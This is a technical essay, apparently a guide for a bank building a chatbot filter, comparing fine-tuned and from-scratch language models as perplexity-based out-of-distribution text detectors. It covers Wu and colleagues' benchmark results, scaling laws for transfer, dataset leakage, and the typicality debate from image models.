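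Wu and colleagues' only evidence for this claim is the same two-dimensional plots that they cite against the fine-tuned model. They made the plots with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve the size of clusters or the distances between them, and the claim is about both. Even taken at face value, the plots fit the claim poorly, because the fine-tuned model's ID texts are more scattered than the from-scratch model's. Only the student model that Wu and colleagues trained to imitate the fine-tuned one has a tighter cluster than the from-scratch model. The from-scratch model's cluster may be less compact than it could be, but the plots provide no evidence that pre-training would have made it more compact. New names and reused sentence patterns can produce overlapping perplexities anyway, so the claim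 remains a conjecture that isn't needed to explain the observed errors.

### Word counts in three languages

For decades the standard language model was the n-gram model, which has no pre-trained weights and computes all its probabilities from counts in one corpus. A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it. If "for" follows 30 of the 40 occurrences of "exchange rate" in the bank's requests, its raw probability estimate after that phrase is 0.75. A continuation that never occurred gets a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. Practical models avoid this with smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen sequences. Kneser-Ney smoothing falls back on shorter sequences and favours words that follow many different words. "Kong" may be frequent in currency requests, but because it always follows "Hong", it gets little probability after other words.

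For a study of classifier uncertainty, Ulmer and colleagues used a Kneser-Ney trigram model to check whether their English, Danish and Finnish OOD test sets clearly differed from the training text. In English, the ID text was CLINC150's requests and the OOD text was its out-of-scope queries. In Danish, the ID text was news and the OOD text was tweets. In Finnish, the ID text was a treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, and the OOD text was a mix of hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry.

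| Language | Perplexity on training text | On new ID text | On OOD text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 32 | 53 | 120 |
| Danish | 113 | 419 | 524 |
| Finnish | 116 | 1,375 | 1,285 |

In English, the trigram model scored OOD text about 1.2 bits per token higher than new ID text, as a detector should. In Danish the difference was only 0.3 bits, and in Finnish the OOD text scored slightly lower than the ID text. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the cause is Finnish grammar, which builds long words by adding several endings, so many word forms are rare even after the tokenizer has split them.

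The increase in bits per token from training text to new ID text supports that reading. It is 0.8 in English, 1.9 in Danish and 3.6 in Finnish. The Finnish model predicted almost any new sentence so poorly that a change of genre no longer showed in its perplexity. Grammar can't be the whole explanation, since the Danish training set had only about 4,400 sentences, against roughly 12,000 for Finnish and 15,000 for English, and the genres also differed. Each test set also has only one perplexity, so the results don't show how well a model would rank individual texts.

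Ulmer and colleagues judged all three datasets too small for training transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and BERT, from scratch. Wu and colleagues trained them from scratch on the same 15,000 English requests and obtained a usable detector. The two results are compatible because Ulmer and colleagues needed accurate labels, whereas a detector only needs to score OOD texts higher than ID ones, which a mediocre language model can do.

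### Recurrent models and outlier exposure

Recurrent networks, which came between n-gram models and transformers, process a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens, so a prediction can depend on more than the last two words. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trained two such models on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of news text, one to predict words and the other to predict characters. The OOD text was answers from a question site, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs. The models scored passages of 70 words or 150 characters by mean surprise. They started each passage afresh, because carrying over a summary from earlier passages would have made the task much easier.

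The word model reached an average AUROC of 81%, ranging from 78% on newsgroup posts to 88% on reviews. The character model's average was slightly lower, at 78%, but catching 90% of the OOD passages with it required flagging 99% of the news passages, compared with 49% for the word model. About a tenth of the OOD passages were more predictable, character by character, than nearly all of the news passages, even though the character model had trained on news.

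Hendrycks and colleagues then briefly trained both models on Wikipedia articles as outliers. This outlier exposure added a penalty that pushed the models towards giving all tokens equal probability on Wikipedia text, roughly as an untrained model does. They still tested on the web texts, which were not part of this training. The word model's AUROC rose to 99%, and the share of news it had to flag fell to about 1%. The character model's AUROC rose to 86%, but it still flagged 89% of the news passages.

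Outlier exposure on the Wikipedia articles raises the model's perplexity on general prose, whereas pre-training on them would have lowered it. For a bank, outlier exposure is an attractive use of broad text, but the detector no longer learns from ID text alone, and the bank has to choose outliers that don't resemble its customers' requests.

Formatting differences between the outliers and the ID text may have contributed to the word model's gain, so its near-perfect result calls for some caution. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a network can learn easy cues that separate the two kinds of text, and they found that making them more alike improved detection. For the character model, they converted Wikipedia to lower case and removed characters that the Penn Treebank lacks, but they describe no such conversion for the word model.

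### How much ID text pre-training replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured what pre-training is worth in units of data. They trained one set of models from scratch on Python code and pre-trained another set on English text before fine-tuning it on the same code. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of equal size would have needed to predict new code equally well. When data was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

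$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here D_T is the additional data that pre-training replaces and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In the main example in "Scaling Laws for Transfer", a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pre-training helped as much as about 1,000 times that amount of additional Python would have. (The paper's fitted formula gives a multiple nearer 500 for this case, so 1,000 is a rough figure.) A bank with 5,000 requests of 60 characters also has 300,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens at three characters per token. If the multiple of 1,000 applied here too, the bank would need five million more requests, about 100 million tokens, for a model trained from scratch to match a pre-trained model's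 predictions. Banking requests are closer to general English than Python is, so the true figure could be higher.

The multiple shrinks as ID data grows, by a factor of about 6.6 for each tenfold increase according to the formula. A larger model doesn't make up for a shortage of ID data, because from-scratch models trained on a fixed dataset stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained ones continued to improve.

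Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether Python hidden in the English corpus explained the benefit. Without fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well on Python as if it had made up 0.3% of the corpus. They then added that much Python to the corpus. If hidden code had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the amount rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer from English, which again suggests that general fluency does more than leakage to lower surprise.

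Hernandez and colleagues found one case in which pre-training hurt. Models with only 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned versions failed to catch up even with far more data. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pre-training to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. Wu and colleagues similarly conjecture that pre-training leaves the weights near a poor solution for the ID text. Ossification only weakly supports their conjecture, though, because they used a model more than 100 times larger and far less text, and Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training helped most under those conditions.

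Later work suggests that how much ID text pre-training can replace depends on the subject. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fine-tuned 15 pre-training checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on five datasets. He fitted a formula in which a term called the transfer gap determines how much fine-tuning data still matters after unlimited pre-training. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for invented biographies from a fictional world. The formula implies that, with unlimited pre-training, going from 100 to 1,000 units of fine-tuning data would lower the loss by about 0.02 on the mathematics papers and 0.36 on the biographies.

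Requests to a bank with its own product names and abbreviations may be closer to the fictional world than to the mathematics papers. If so, they are worth more than one would estimate from Hernandez and colleagues' multiple. Barnett's estimates are rough, however. The gap for a cat's genome was 0.55, smaller than for a statistics textbook. He attributes the small gap to the genome having little structure to learn. He also cautions against extending the results to much larger models.

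Hernandez et al. and Barnett measured how well a model predicts the target text, but a detector needs OOD text to have higher perplexity than in-distribution text. Pre-training that replaces five million banking requests also lowers the perplexity of recipes, whereas five million real requests would lower the perplexity of banking text far more than that of recipes. The multiple of 1,000 therefore overstates the value of pre-training to a detector, and pre-training may even make some OOD texts harder to detect.

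### More text or more kinds of text

If the bank collects more requests from the same kinds of customer, the training text includes more shop names and spellings. The surprise of new ID text then falls and varies less, so the bank can lower the threshold. The surprise of recipes and medical questions changes little, so the detector catches more of them. The library question is harder to catch this way, because the additional banking requests also lower the surprise of "Is there a fee to transfer my".

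Adding other kinds of text has a less certain effect. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English pre-training text with code in other programming languages, the benefit for Python rose about tenfold for models with no Python training, a gain they call modest. Their formulas give only about a fourfold rise for models trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Support chats from an online shop might similarly teach the bank's model some useful phrasing, but they would also make questions about parcels and returns less surprising to the model, and the detector should flag those questions. A model trained from scratch on a corpus as broad as the Pile is a base model, like Pythia.

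Training from scratch helps the detector only to the extent that the training text is narrow, but that text still has to cover everything the assistant should accept. If a bank starts to offer mortgages, it has to add mortgage requests to the training set, even though they will make an estate agent's questions easier to predict and so harder to detect.

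## The two models compared on the same datasets

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector in a paper at the 2023 Association for Computational Linguistics conference. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 checkpoint on a set of in-distribution texts and trained the same architecture from random weights on the same texts. They then used each model to score the same test texts by mean surprise. The from-scratch model had the higher AUROC in all 13 tests across five datasets, by 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points.

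### What the detectors had to tell apart

Of the five datasets, CLINC150 is the closest to the bank's situation. Its intents include money transfers and credit-card rewards, and the test set has 4,500 new ID queries and 1,000 OOD ones. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that paid crowd workers wrote both kinds. Some OOD queries are failed attempts at one of the 150 intents, and the rest are responses to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and other sites. "How high are the rewards on my discover card" is ID, and "what's the extended zipcode for my address" is OOD. Larson and colleagues put every query in lower case and removed the closing punctuation, so style gives a detector almost no help and the shift is close to purely semantic.

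The ID part of ROSTD consists of requests to an assistant about alarms, reminders and the weather. The OOD part comes from *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019). Annotators saw five examples of each ID intent and wrote sentences that fit none of those intents. Two other annotators checked each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The resulting 4,590 sentences include "fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?" ROSTD should be much easier than CLINC150 because its 30,521 training requests cover only three subjects, while CLINC150 covers ten broad domains.

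In SST, the OOD texts differ from the ID texts in genre as well as content. The ID texts are sentences from the same film-review collection as SST-2. The 2,000 OOD texts are equal samples of newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from two datasets about whether one statement follows from another.

For 20 Newsgroups and AG News, Wu and colleagues treated one class as ID and all the others as OOD, then repeated the test with each class in turn. The ID and OOD texts therefore have a similar format. This set-up comes from *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021), which also removed punctuation, numbers and common function words from the newsgroup posts. Wu and colleagues used the same numbers of posts but don't say whether they cleaned them in the same way. If they did, the posts would look very unlike the web prose that GPT-2 trained on.

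### The from-scratch model's lead

All results in the table are percentages.

| Test | ID training texts | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, from-scratch | FAR95, fine-tuned | FAR95, from-scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 89.76 ± 0.13 | 91.73 ± 0.12 | 33.77 ± 0.91 | 28.31 ± 0.40 |
| SST | 8,544 | 92.67 ± 0.19 | 96.60 ± 0.65 | 33.67 ± 1.21 | 17.98 ± 3.47 |
| ROSTD | 30,521 | 98.67 ± 0.04 | 99.10 ± 0.03 | 6.27 ± 0.30 | 3.88 ± 0.22 |
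| Newsgroups: computing | 2,857 | 87.60 ± 0.22 | 91.29 ± 0.60 | 54.98 ± 0.88 | 49.36 ± 5.08 |
| Newsgroups: recreation | 2,301 | 74.41 ± 0.25 | 85.36 ± 0.56 | 73.04 ± 0.31 | 64.28 ± 3.66 |
| Newsgroups: science | 2,311 | 63.15 ± 0.24 | 67.80 ± 0.23 | 86.21 ± 0.34 | 85.12 ± 0.23 |
| Newsgroups: miscellaneous | 577 | 83.27 ± 0.11 | 85.01 ± 0.25 | 56.28 ± 0.72 | 63.56 ± 2.00 |
| Newsgroups: politics | 1,531 | 75.37 ± 0.33 | 87.53 ± 0.17 | 71.32 ± 0.44 | 51.32 ± 0.62 |
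| Newsgroups: religion | 1,419 | 75.75 ± 0.27 | 86.48 ± 0.18 | 75.53 ± 0.49 | 58.57 ± 1.23 |
| AG News: business | 30,000 | 89.19 ± 0.10 | 91.49 ± 0.16 | 67.63 ± 0.24 | 32.56 ± 0.87 |
| AG News: science | 30,000 | 76.52 ± 0.14 | 83.76 ± 0.09 | 63.95 ± 0.42 | 54.42 ± 0.31 |
| AG News: sports | 30,000 | 91.46 ± 0.19 | 97.00 ± 0.08 | 30.79 ± 0.52 | 10.75 ± 0.39 |
| AG News: world | 30,000 | 84.19 ± 0.07 | 89.46 ± 0.05 | 48.24 ± 0.42 | 38.51 ± 0.59 |

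The median lead in AUROC is 4.7 points. On CLINC150 it is only 2.0, so the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from about 10% to 8%. At the FAR95 threshold, the fine-tuned model flags about 1,520 of the 4,500 ID queries and the from-scratch model about 1,270. A bank would benefit from the 250 fewer false alarms, but either model would still wrongly flag many of its customers' queries.

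The ± values are presumably standard deviations over repeated training runs, although Wu and colleagues don't say how many. These values don't include the error from the limited test set. That error is roughly half a point of AUROC for CLINC150 by a standard approximation, and it should be smaller for the difference between two models that scored the same queries. The 2.0-point lead is therefore unlikely to be due to which queries happened to be in the test set.

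The from-scratch model won all 13 tests, but this is weaker evidence than 13 independent wins because the six newsgroup tests reuse the same posts and the four news tests reuse the same articles. Counting each dataset once leaves five wins out of five, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries if neither method were better.

The fine-tuned model does better than the from-scratch model only once, in FAR95 on the miscellaneous newsgroup class. Wu and colleagues report false alarms on 56% of ID posts for the fine-tuned model and 64% for the from-scratch model, although the from-scratch model has the higher AUROC. The class has only 577 training posts, the fewest of any test, so unseen words may have raised the perplexities of ordinary ID posts. But the test set has only 382 ID posts, so the difference is about 28 false alarms.

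Results for a single from-scratch model are also less predictable in some tests. On the computing newsgroups, its FAR95 has a standard deviation of 5 points, about as large as its average lead over the fine-tuned model. With different random starting weights or a different order of training texts, a from-scratch detector could easily raise more false alarms than the fine-tuned one. The bank would probably train only one model, but it would be safer to compare several before choosing.

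The amount of ID text doesn't explain the size of the lead. Among the newsgroup classes, the lead is 1.7 points with 577 posts, 12.2 with 1,531 and 3.7 with 2,857. On AG News, which has 30,000 articles per class, the leads range from 2.3 to 7.2 points. Wu and colleagues don't report how GPT-2 scored the same texts before fine-tuning. Those scores would help separate, for each class, how surprising the text was to the original model from how much fine-tuning improved the result.

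### DATE and MDF+IMLM

Wu and colleagues also ran two rival detectors, neither of which uses next-token perplexity.

DATE, the method of Manolache and colleagues, trains a discriminator network to detect substituted words. During training, a small generator network replaces some words of an ID text with plausible alternatives, at positions set by a pattern from a fixed list. For example, "my card was declined yesterday" might become "my card was refused today". The discriminator learns to identify which words were replaced and which pattern was used. To score a new text, DATE runs the discriminator on the unchanged text and averages the probabilities that each word is original. This average should be lower for unfamiliar text.

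Manolache and colleagues trained both networks from scratch. They argued that pre-training would bring in knowledge of the outliers and make the model treat them as normal, which is close to Wu and colleagues' own worry about leakage. (Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite DATE as an example of fine-tuning a pre-trained model.)

MDF+IMLM (Xu et al., 2021) starts from a pre-trained model, usually BERT. The method combines the vectors that several of the model's layers produce for each text and fits a boundary around the in-distribution texts. Its score therefore depends on where a text lies in the model's vector space, not on how well the model predicts the text's words.

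The next table gives AUROC for all four detectors, averaged over the classes of 20 Newsgroups and AG News. The figures for DATE and MDF+IMLM come from Wu and colleagues' own runs.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned perplexity | From-scratch perplexity | DATE | MDF+IMLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| SST | 92.7 | 96.6 | 82.2 | 96.8 |
| ROSTD | 98.7 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
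| 20 Newsgroups (mean of 6) | 76.6 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| AG News (mean of 4) | 85.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 91.3 |

From-scratch perplexity comes first or close to first on every dataset, not counting a student model that Wu and colleagues trained to imitate the fine-tuned one. The student beats both perplexity models in every test. From-scratch perplexity leads DATE only slightly on the topic classes. Wu and colleagues' run of DATE scored 3 to 4 points lower on two newsgroup classes than Manolache and colleagues had reported. With the originally reported figures, DATE's averages rise to 83.2 on 20 Newsgroups and 90.0 on AG News, and from-scratch perplexity beats DATE on only five of the ten classes.

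DATE beats fine-tuned perplexity on both topic datasets, so the advantage of avoiding pre-training there isn't limited to GPT-2 or next-token prediction. However, MDF+IMLM uses a pre-trained model and still has the best average on AG News. Xu and colleagues also reported 99.9% on SST with RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT. The problem therefore seems to be using a pre-trained model's perplexity as the score, rather than pre-training itself. Using vectors instead doesn't always work, though, as MDF+IMLM does badly on CLINC150, where OOD queries differ from ID ones only in what the user wants.

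Wu and colleagues attribute MDF+IMLM's strength on AG News to variation in text length, arguing that perplexity fluctuates more when lengths vary more. They report a variation of 36.6 for AG News and about 7 or 8 for the other datasets, which is surprisingly low if those datasets include newsgroup posts. They didn't compare texts of equal length to test the explanation.

### Dating the test texts

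The leakage that Wu and colleagues suspected can't have involved texts that nobody had published when OpenAI, GPT-2's developer, collected the pre-training corpus.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe building the corpus, WebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used only links with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes, and excluded links created after December 2017 and all Wikipedia pages. The cutoff applies to the links, so a page linked to in 2016 could contain newer text by the time they downloaded it. But the corpus can't contain anything written after OpenAI first released GPT-2, which was on 14 February 2019 according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*.

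CLINC150 appeared in September 2019 and ROSTD in December 2019. Neither Larson and colleagues nor Gangal and colleagues say when their crowd workers and annotators wrote the sentences, so the publication dates alone don't prove that the texts are newer than WebText. But a query could have leaked into WebText only if someone had put it on a public web page and a Reddit user had linked to that page before 2018. That is very unlikely for sentences that researchers had collected privately and not yet published.

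Near copies are harder to rule out. Some CLINC150 workers received prompts based on Quora topics, and ROSTD's sentences average fewer than seven words. People may well have asked "where can I learn something new every day?" on many forums before an annotator wrote it for ROSTD. If so, the sentence was in GPT-2's training data, but only because it is a common question, and for a sentence like that leakage hardly differs from general fluency.

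Leaked test sets therefore can't reasonably explain why the from-scratch model leads by 2.0 points on CLINC150 and 0.4 on ROSTD. General fluency is the better explanation for both. This is an inference by elimination, though, so some other effect of starting from pre-trained weights could also contribute.

The remaining datasets are old enough to have leaked into WebText. The newsgroup posts date from the 1990s, and AG News and the sources of SST's OOD texts were public by 2016. The from-scratch model's lead is also larger on these datasets, at 3.9 points on SST and averages of 7.3 on 20 Newsgroups and 5.1 on AG News. A larger lead would be expected if leakage mattered, but it is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways. On ROSTD, for instance, both models score near 99%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. In 20 Newsgroups and AG News, the ID and OOD texts also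 come from the same collection. If WebText contained part of that collection, it probably contained texts of both kinds, and leakage would have lowered the perplexity of ID texts too.

One result does look like what a small amount of leakage would produce. When business news is the ID class, the fine-tuned model has an AUROC of 89% but a FAR95 of 68%, about twice the from-scratch model's. This means a small group of OOD articles has very low perplexity under the fine-tuned model. They might be news-agency stories that many websites copied, or they might be easy to predict. Developers can't check whether WebText contains those articles because OpenAI never published it, but they could repeat the test with newer articles.

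### The same settings for different needs

Wu and colleagues trained all models with batches of 8 texts and a learning rate of 0.00005. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. They list the number of epochs for the fine-tuned model and the student but not for the from-scratch model, which presumably had the same number. On CLINC150, 5 epochs come to 9,375 training steps.

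The same settings may not suit both models equally well. A learning rate of 0.00005 is common for fine-tuning, but developers usually use one several times higher to train a model of this size from scratch. The from-scratch model may therefore predict text much less well than it could have. The fine-tuned model may have trained for too long on 20 Newsgroups, since 30 passes over a few thousand posts could easily lead it to memorise them. Wu and colleagues don't mention stopping early or choosing a checkpoint by its loss on held-out text.

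It isn't clear which model this favours. More training would improve the from-scratch model's predictions of ID text, but it might also improve its predictions of OOD text that shares the same phrases. Overtraining could explain some of the fine-tuned model's large deficits on the newsgroup classes, but it is less likely to explain the deficits on the other four datasets, where the model trained for only 5 epochs. A fairer comparison would tune each model's learning rate separately and report AUROC after different numbers of epochs.

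Text length may also affect the two models differently. Later words are usually easier to predict because there is more context, and a pre-trained model is better at using that context. The fine-tuned model's mean surprise could therefore be much lower on a long OOD post than on a short one about the same subject, while the from-scratch model's could be nearly the same on both. The limit of 128 tokens per text reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues report no results by length. SST's OOD set mixes short captions with newsgroup posts, so the 3.9-point lead on SST could partly reflect length.

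The results also come from one small architecture. Gangal and colleagues had already trained a simpler language model from scratch on the same ID requests in ROSTD. Its AUROC was 95.4%, lower than that of both GPT-2 models, so training from scratch doesn't by itself guarantee the better result. Part of the difference may come from their score, which was the likelihood of the whole sentence, not divided by its length. All five datasets are in English, and the two models could rank differently on a language like Finnish, where a from-scratch model encounters far more unseen word forms.

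### Training and scoring costs

Training cost gives little reason to prefer either model at this size. Each model took half an hour to train on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. Wu and colleagues report 248 million trainable parameters. That figure must include both the fine-tuned teacher and its student, because Microsoft lists the smallest GPT-2 at 124 million. Pre-training GPT-2 was expensive, but OpenAI has already paid for it and anyone can download the checkpoint.

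Both detectors need the same amount of compute to score a text, since both have the same 12 layers and process each text once. Wu and colleagues report no scoring times. For DATE, Manolache and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds per text on an older consumer graphics card, or 50 seconds for 10,000 messages. DATE's discriminator has only 4 layers, so GPT-2 would probably be somewhat slower on the same card, but still fast enough for a chat assistant. MDF+IMLM needs an extra step to fit its boundary, and Wu and colleagues describe that kind of step as sensitive to its settings.

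The main extra work with the from-scratch model is experimentation, because its results vary more between runs in some tests and there is no published recipe for training on a few thousand bank requests. Training three or four versions and comparing their false alarms on held-out requests would still take only an afternoon. The difference in training resources would be much larger for a model with several billion parameters, because fine-tuning could use LoRA while training from scratch would have to update every weight.

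### Larger and newer models

A search of arXiv found no repeat of this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, although one may have appeared elsewhere. In the closest later work, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared each fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of its own base model. They trained no models from scratch, so their results don't show which of the two perplexity scores would work better with larger models.

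A larger base model could shift the comparison in either direction. After fine-tuning, it predicts in-distribution requests better, which should make them easier to accept, but it also better predicts out-of-distribution text such as recipes and medical questions. The from-scratch model would gain little from extra parameters, as Hernandez and colleagues found when the amount of data was fixed. The outcome depends on whether the larger base model improves more on the bank's requests or on other text, which nobody appears to have measured.

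Anyone who repeats the experiment with a newer model will need new test texts. The dates make leakage very unlikely for GPT-2, but CLINC150 and ROSTD have been public since 2019, so a model from 2025 may well have trained on both. GPT-2's training set, WebText, was also much smaller, at 40 gigabytes of text or perhaps 10 billion tokens, while Zhang and colleagues mention a model trained on 7 trillion.

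## Errors that both models share

A larger base model or a bigger sample of banking requests would improve a detector's predictions, but some errors would remain even if the predictions were perfect, as happens with a biased coin.

Suppose that every ID text is a record of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A perfect model gives heads a probability of 0.9 at every toss, so its loss is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. A typical text has about 90 heads and 10 tails, so its average loss is 0.47 bits per toss and its perplexity is 1.38. Suppose that a faulty recorder instead writes "heads" 100 times, regardless of how the coin lands. Its output is OOD, but the average loss is only 0.15 bits per toss and the perplexity is 1.11, lower than a typical ID text's.

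| Text of 100 tosses | Mean surprise | Perplexity | Different texts of this kind | Share of ID texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tails | 0.15 bits | 1.11 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10 tails | 0.47 bits | 1.38 | 17 trillion | 13% |
| 20 tails | 0.79 bits | 1.72 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

The coin itself produces an all-heads text only about once in 37,600 records. The detector therefore scores the faulty recorder's output as more likely to be ID than almost every actual ID text, which gives the detector an AUROC of nearly 0%.

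Consider texts that record 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The all-heads text is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular text with exactly 10 tails. But there are 17 trillion texts with 10 tails, so the coin produces some text of that kind about 5,000 times as often as the all-heads text. Perplexity depends on the probability of one exact text, not on how many similar texts there are.

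Neither way of training removes this error. With enough ID texts, a fine-tuned model and a from-scratch model would both learn the coin's true probabilities and give the all-heads text a perplexity of 1.11. Averaging over length doesn't remove the error either, because every text has 100 tosses.

### The same error in image models

Researchers first studied this problem closely in models of images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on one collection of images and measured the surprise on another (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). Most of their tests used Glow, a flow model, which converts an image into a vector through reversible steps, so it can compute an exact probability density. They reported bits per dimension, which is the total surprise divided by the number of values that describe an image. This is the counterpart of mean surprise per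 token.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | New FashionMNIST images | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |

In both cases, the OOD images scored more than one bit per dimension lower than the ID images. The whole range of scores had shifted, so the difference didn't come from a few odd images. The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts pixel values one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. With Glow it happened throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

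The error does not occur in the opposite direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it did not score the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles as more familiar. House numbers, like the all-heads text, are easy to predict and need few bits under almost any model that has learned the basics. A Glow model trained on them needs 2.06 bits per dimension, only 0.33 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model needs for the same images.

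These image models trained only on ID images, so neither leakage nor fluency from pre-training can explain the reversed rankings. A from-scratch language model could in principle fail the same way, but its AUROC never fell below 67% in Wu and colleagues' 13 tests, so complete reversals are not the usual result for text.

### Typical inputs and probable inputs

One explanation puts the blame on the criterion, the rule that a detector should flag improbable inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that a detector should instead check whether an input belongs to the typical set. This set contains the inputs whose mean surprise is close to the source's average, called its entropy. In the notation used earlier, with H for the entropy and ε for a small tolerance, a text x is typical if

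$$\left| s(x) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

For the coin, H is 0.47 bits. With enough tosses, nearly all in-distribution texts fall inside the typical set, although the most probable text lies outside it. The image models were consistent with this account. The clothing model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

The resulting test flags text with unusually low or high surprise. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy from the training data and set the tolerance with held-out data. In the coin example, a detector could flag any text whose number of tails differs from 10 by at least 7. It would catch the faulty recorder every time and wrongly flag about 2.8% of ID texts.

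The typicality test also fails on another source. Suppose a clerk tosses the same coin 100 times and writes down all the heads before all the tails. The number of tails has the same distribution as in ID texts, so the perplexities do too. Both the ordinary threshold and the typicality test have an AUROC of 50% on the clerk's records, although a person would recognise them at once.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a general version of this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If different inputs can have the same score, then even with a perfect model, some OOD source produces the same distribution of scores as the ID source, and the test does no better than chance at telling them apart. Comparing detectors therefore requires first deciding which OOD sources matter, such as medical questions, spam or new banking products.

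A test that uses the order of the token surprisals would detect the clerk's sequence. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) converts inputs into sequences that should look like random noise for in-distribution data, and flags those that don't. The clerk's sequence would be flagged because all its tails come at the end. By the same proof, however, this test must miss some other source.

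### The model or the criterion

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject typicality as the explanation for the image results. They argue that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. The true probability of a house number is then zero, so a model that gives it a higher probability than a photograph of a frog is wrong.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. They use the example of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. One can remove a single text with 10 tails from the coin's typical set and replace it with the all-heads text. The new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability. The theory doesn't explain why a detector should accept the removed text but flag the far more probable all-heads one.

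A tiny modelling error can make out-of-distribution (OOD) texts score as more probable than genuine requests. Suppose customers send each of a million possible texts equally often, and never send 10,000 others. If a model wrongly gives 1% of its total probability to those 10,000 OOD texts, spread evenly, each scores as slightly more probable than any genuine request. The surprise of a genuine request rises by only about 0.015 bits for the whole text, so the error is very hard to detect from held-out perplexity. If there are only 100 OOD texts, an error of 0.01% is enough to rank them above genuine requests.

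Ordinary training does little to correct this kind of error, because it uses no OOD texts. In a further experiment, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained an image model to also lower the probability of the OOD images that had caused errors, and it still gave high probability to ID images. The architecture could therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training had found. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, also attribute the errors to the models. They found that flows learn relations between neighbouring pixels that aren't specific to the training images.

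Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, defend the opposite position. Their argument is about continuous inputs, for which a model gives a density instead of a probability. Density depends on how the input is measured. If a new scale spreads some points further apart, their density falls, although the objects haven't changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a wide class of sources, a reversible change of scale can rank the points by density in almost any order. In one such representation every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate any of them. They argue that density alone can't define what is anomalous, because the choice of scale can reverse the answer.

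These proofs don't apply directly to language models, which assign probabilities to discrete tokens. Le Lan and Dinh point out that text involves a similar choice, since a developer decides which strings count as the same. Suppose a transfer request has ten tokens. The amount takes 10 bits, because customers send many different sums, and the other nine tokens take 2 bits each, so the mean is 2.8 bits. An OOD text with no amounts has a mean of 2.5 bits and therefore looks more familiar. If the developer replaces every sum with the same placeholder, which the model can predict with almost no bits, the request's mean falls to about 1.8 bits and the order reverses. This can happen even when both models perfectly match the distribution of the text they receive.

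The two sides disagree mainly about whether ID and OOD sources overlap, that is, whether the ID source could also produce the OOD inputs. If they don't overlap, a perfect model gives every OOD input zero probability, and no change of representation can rank an OOD input above an ID one. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images would create some overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that they can't test their assumption that there is none.

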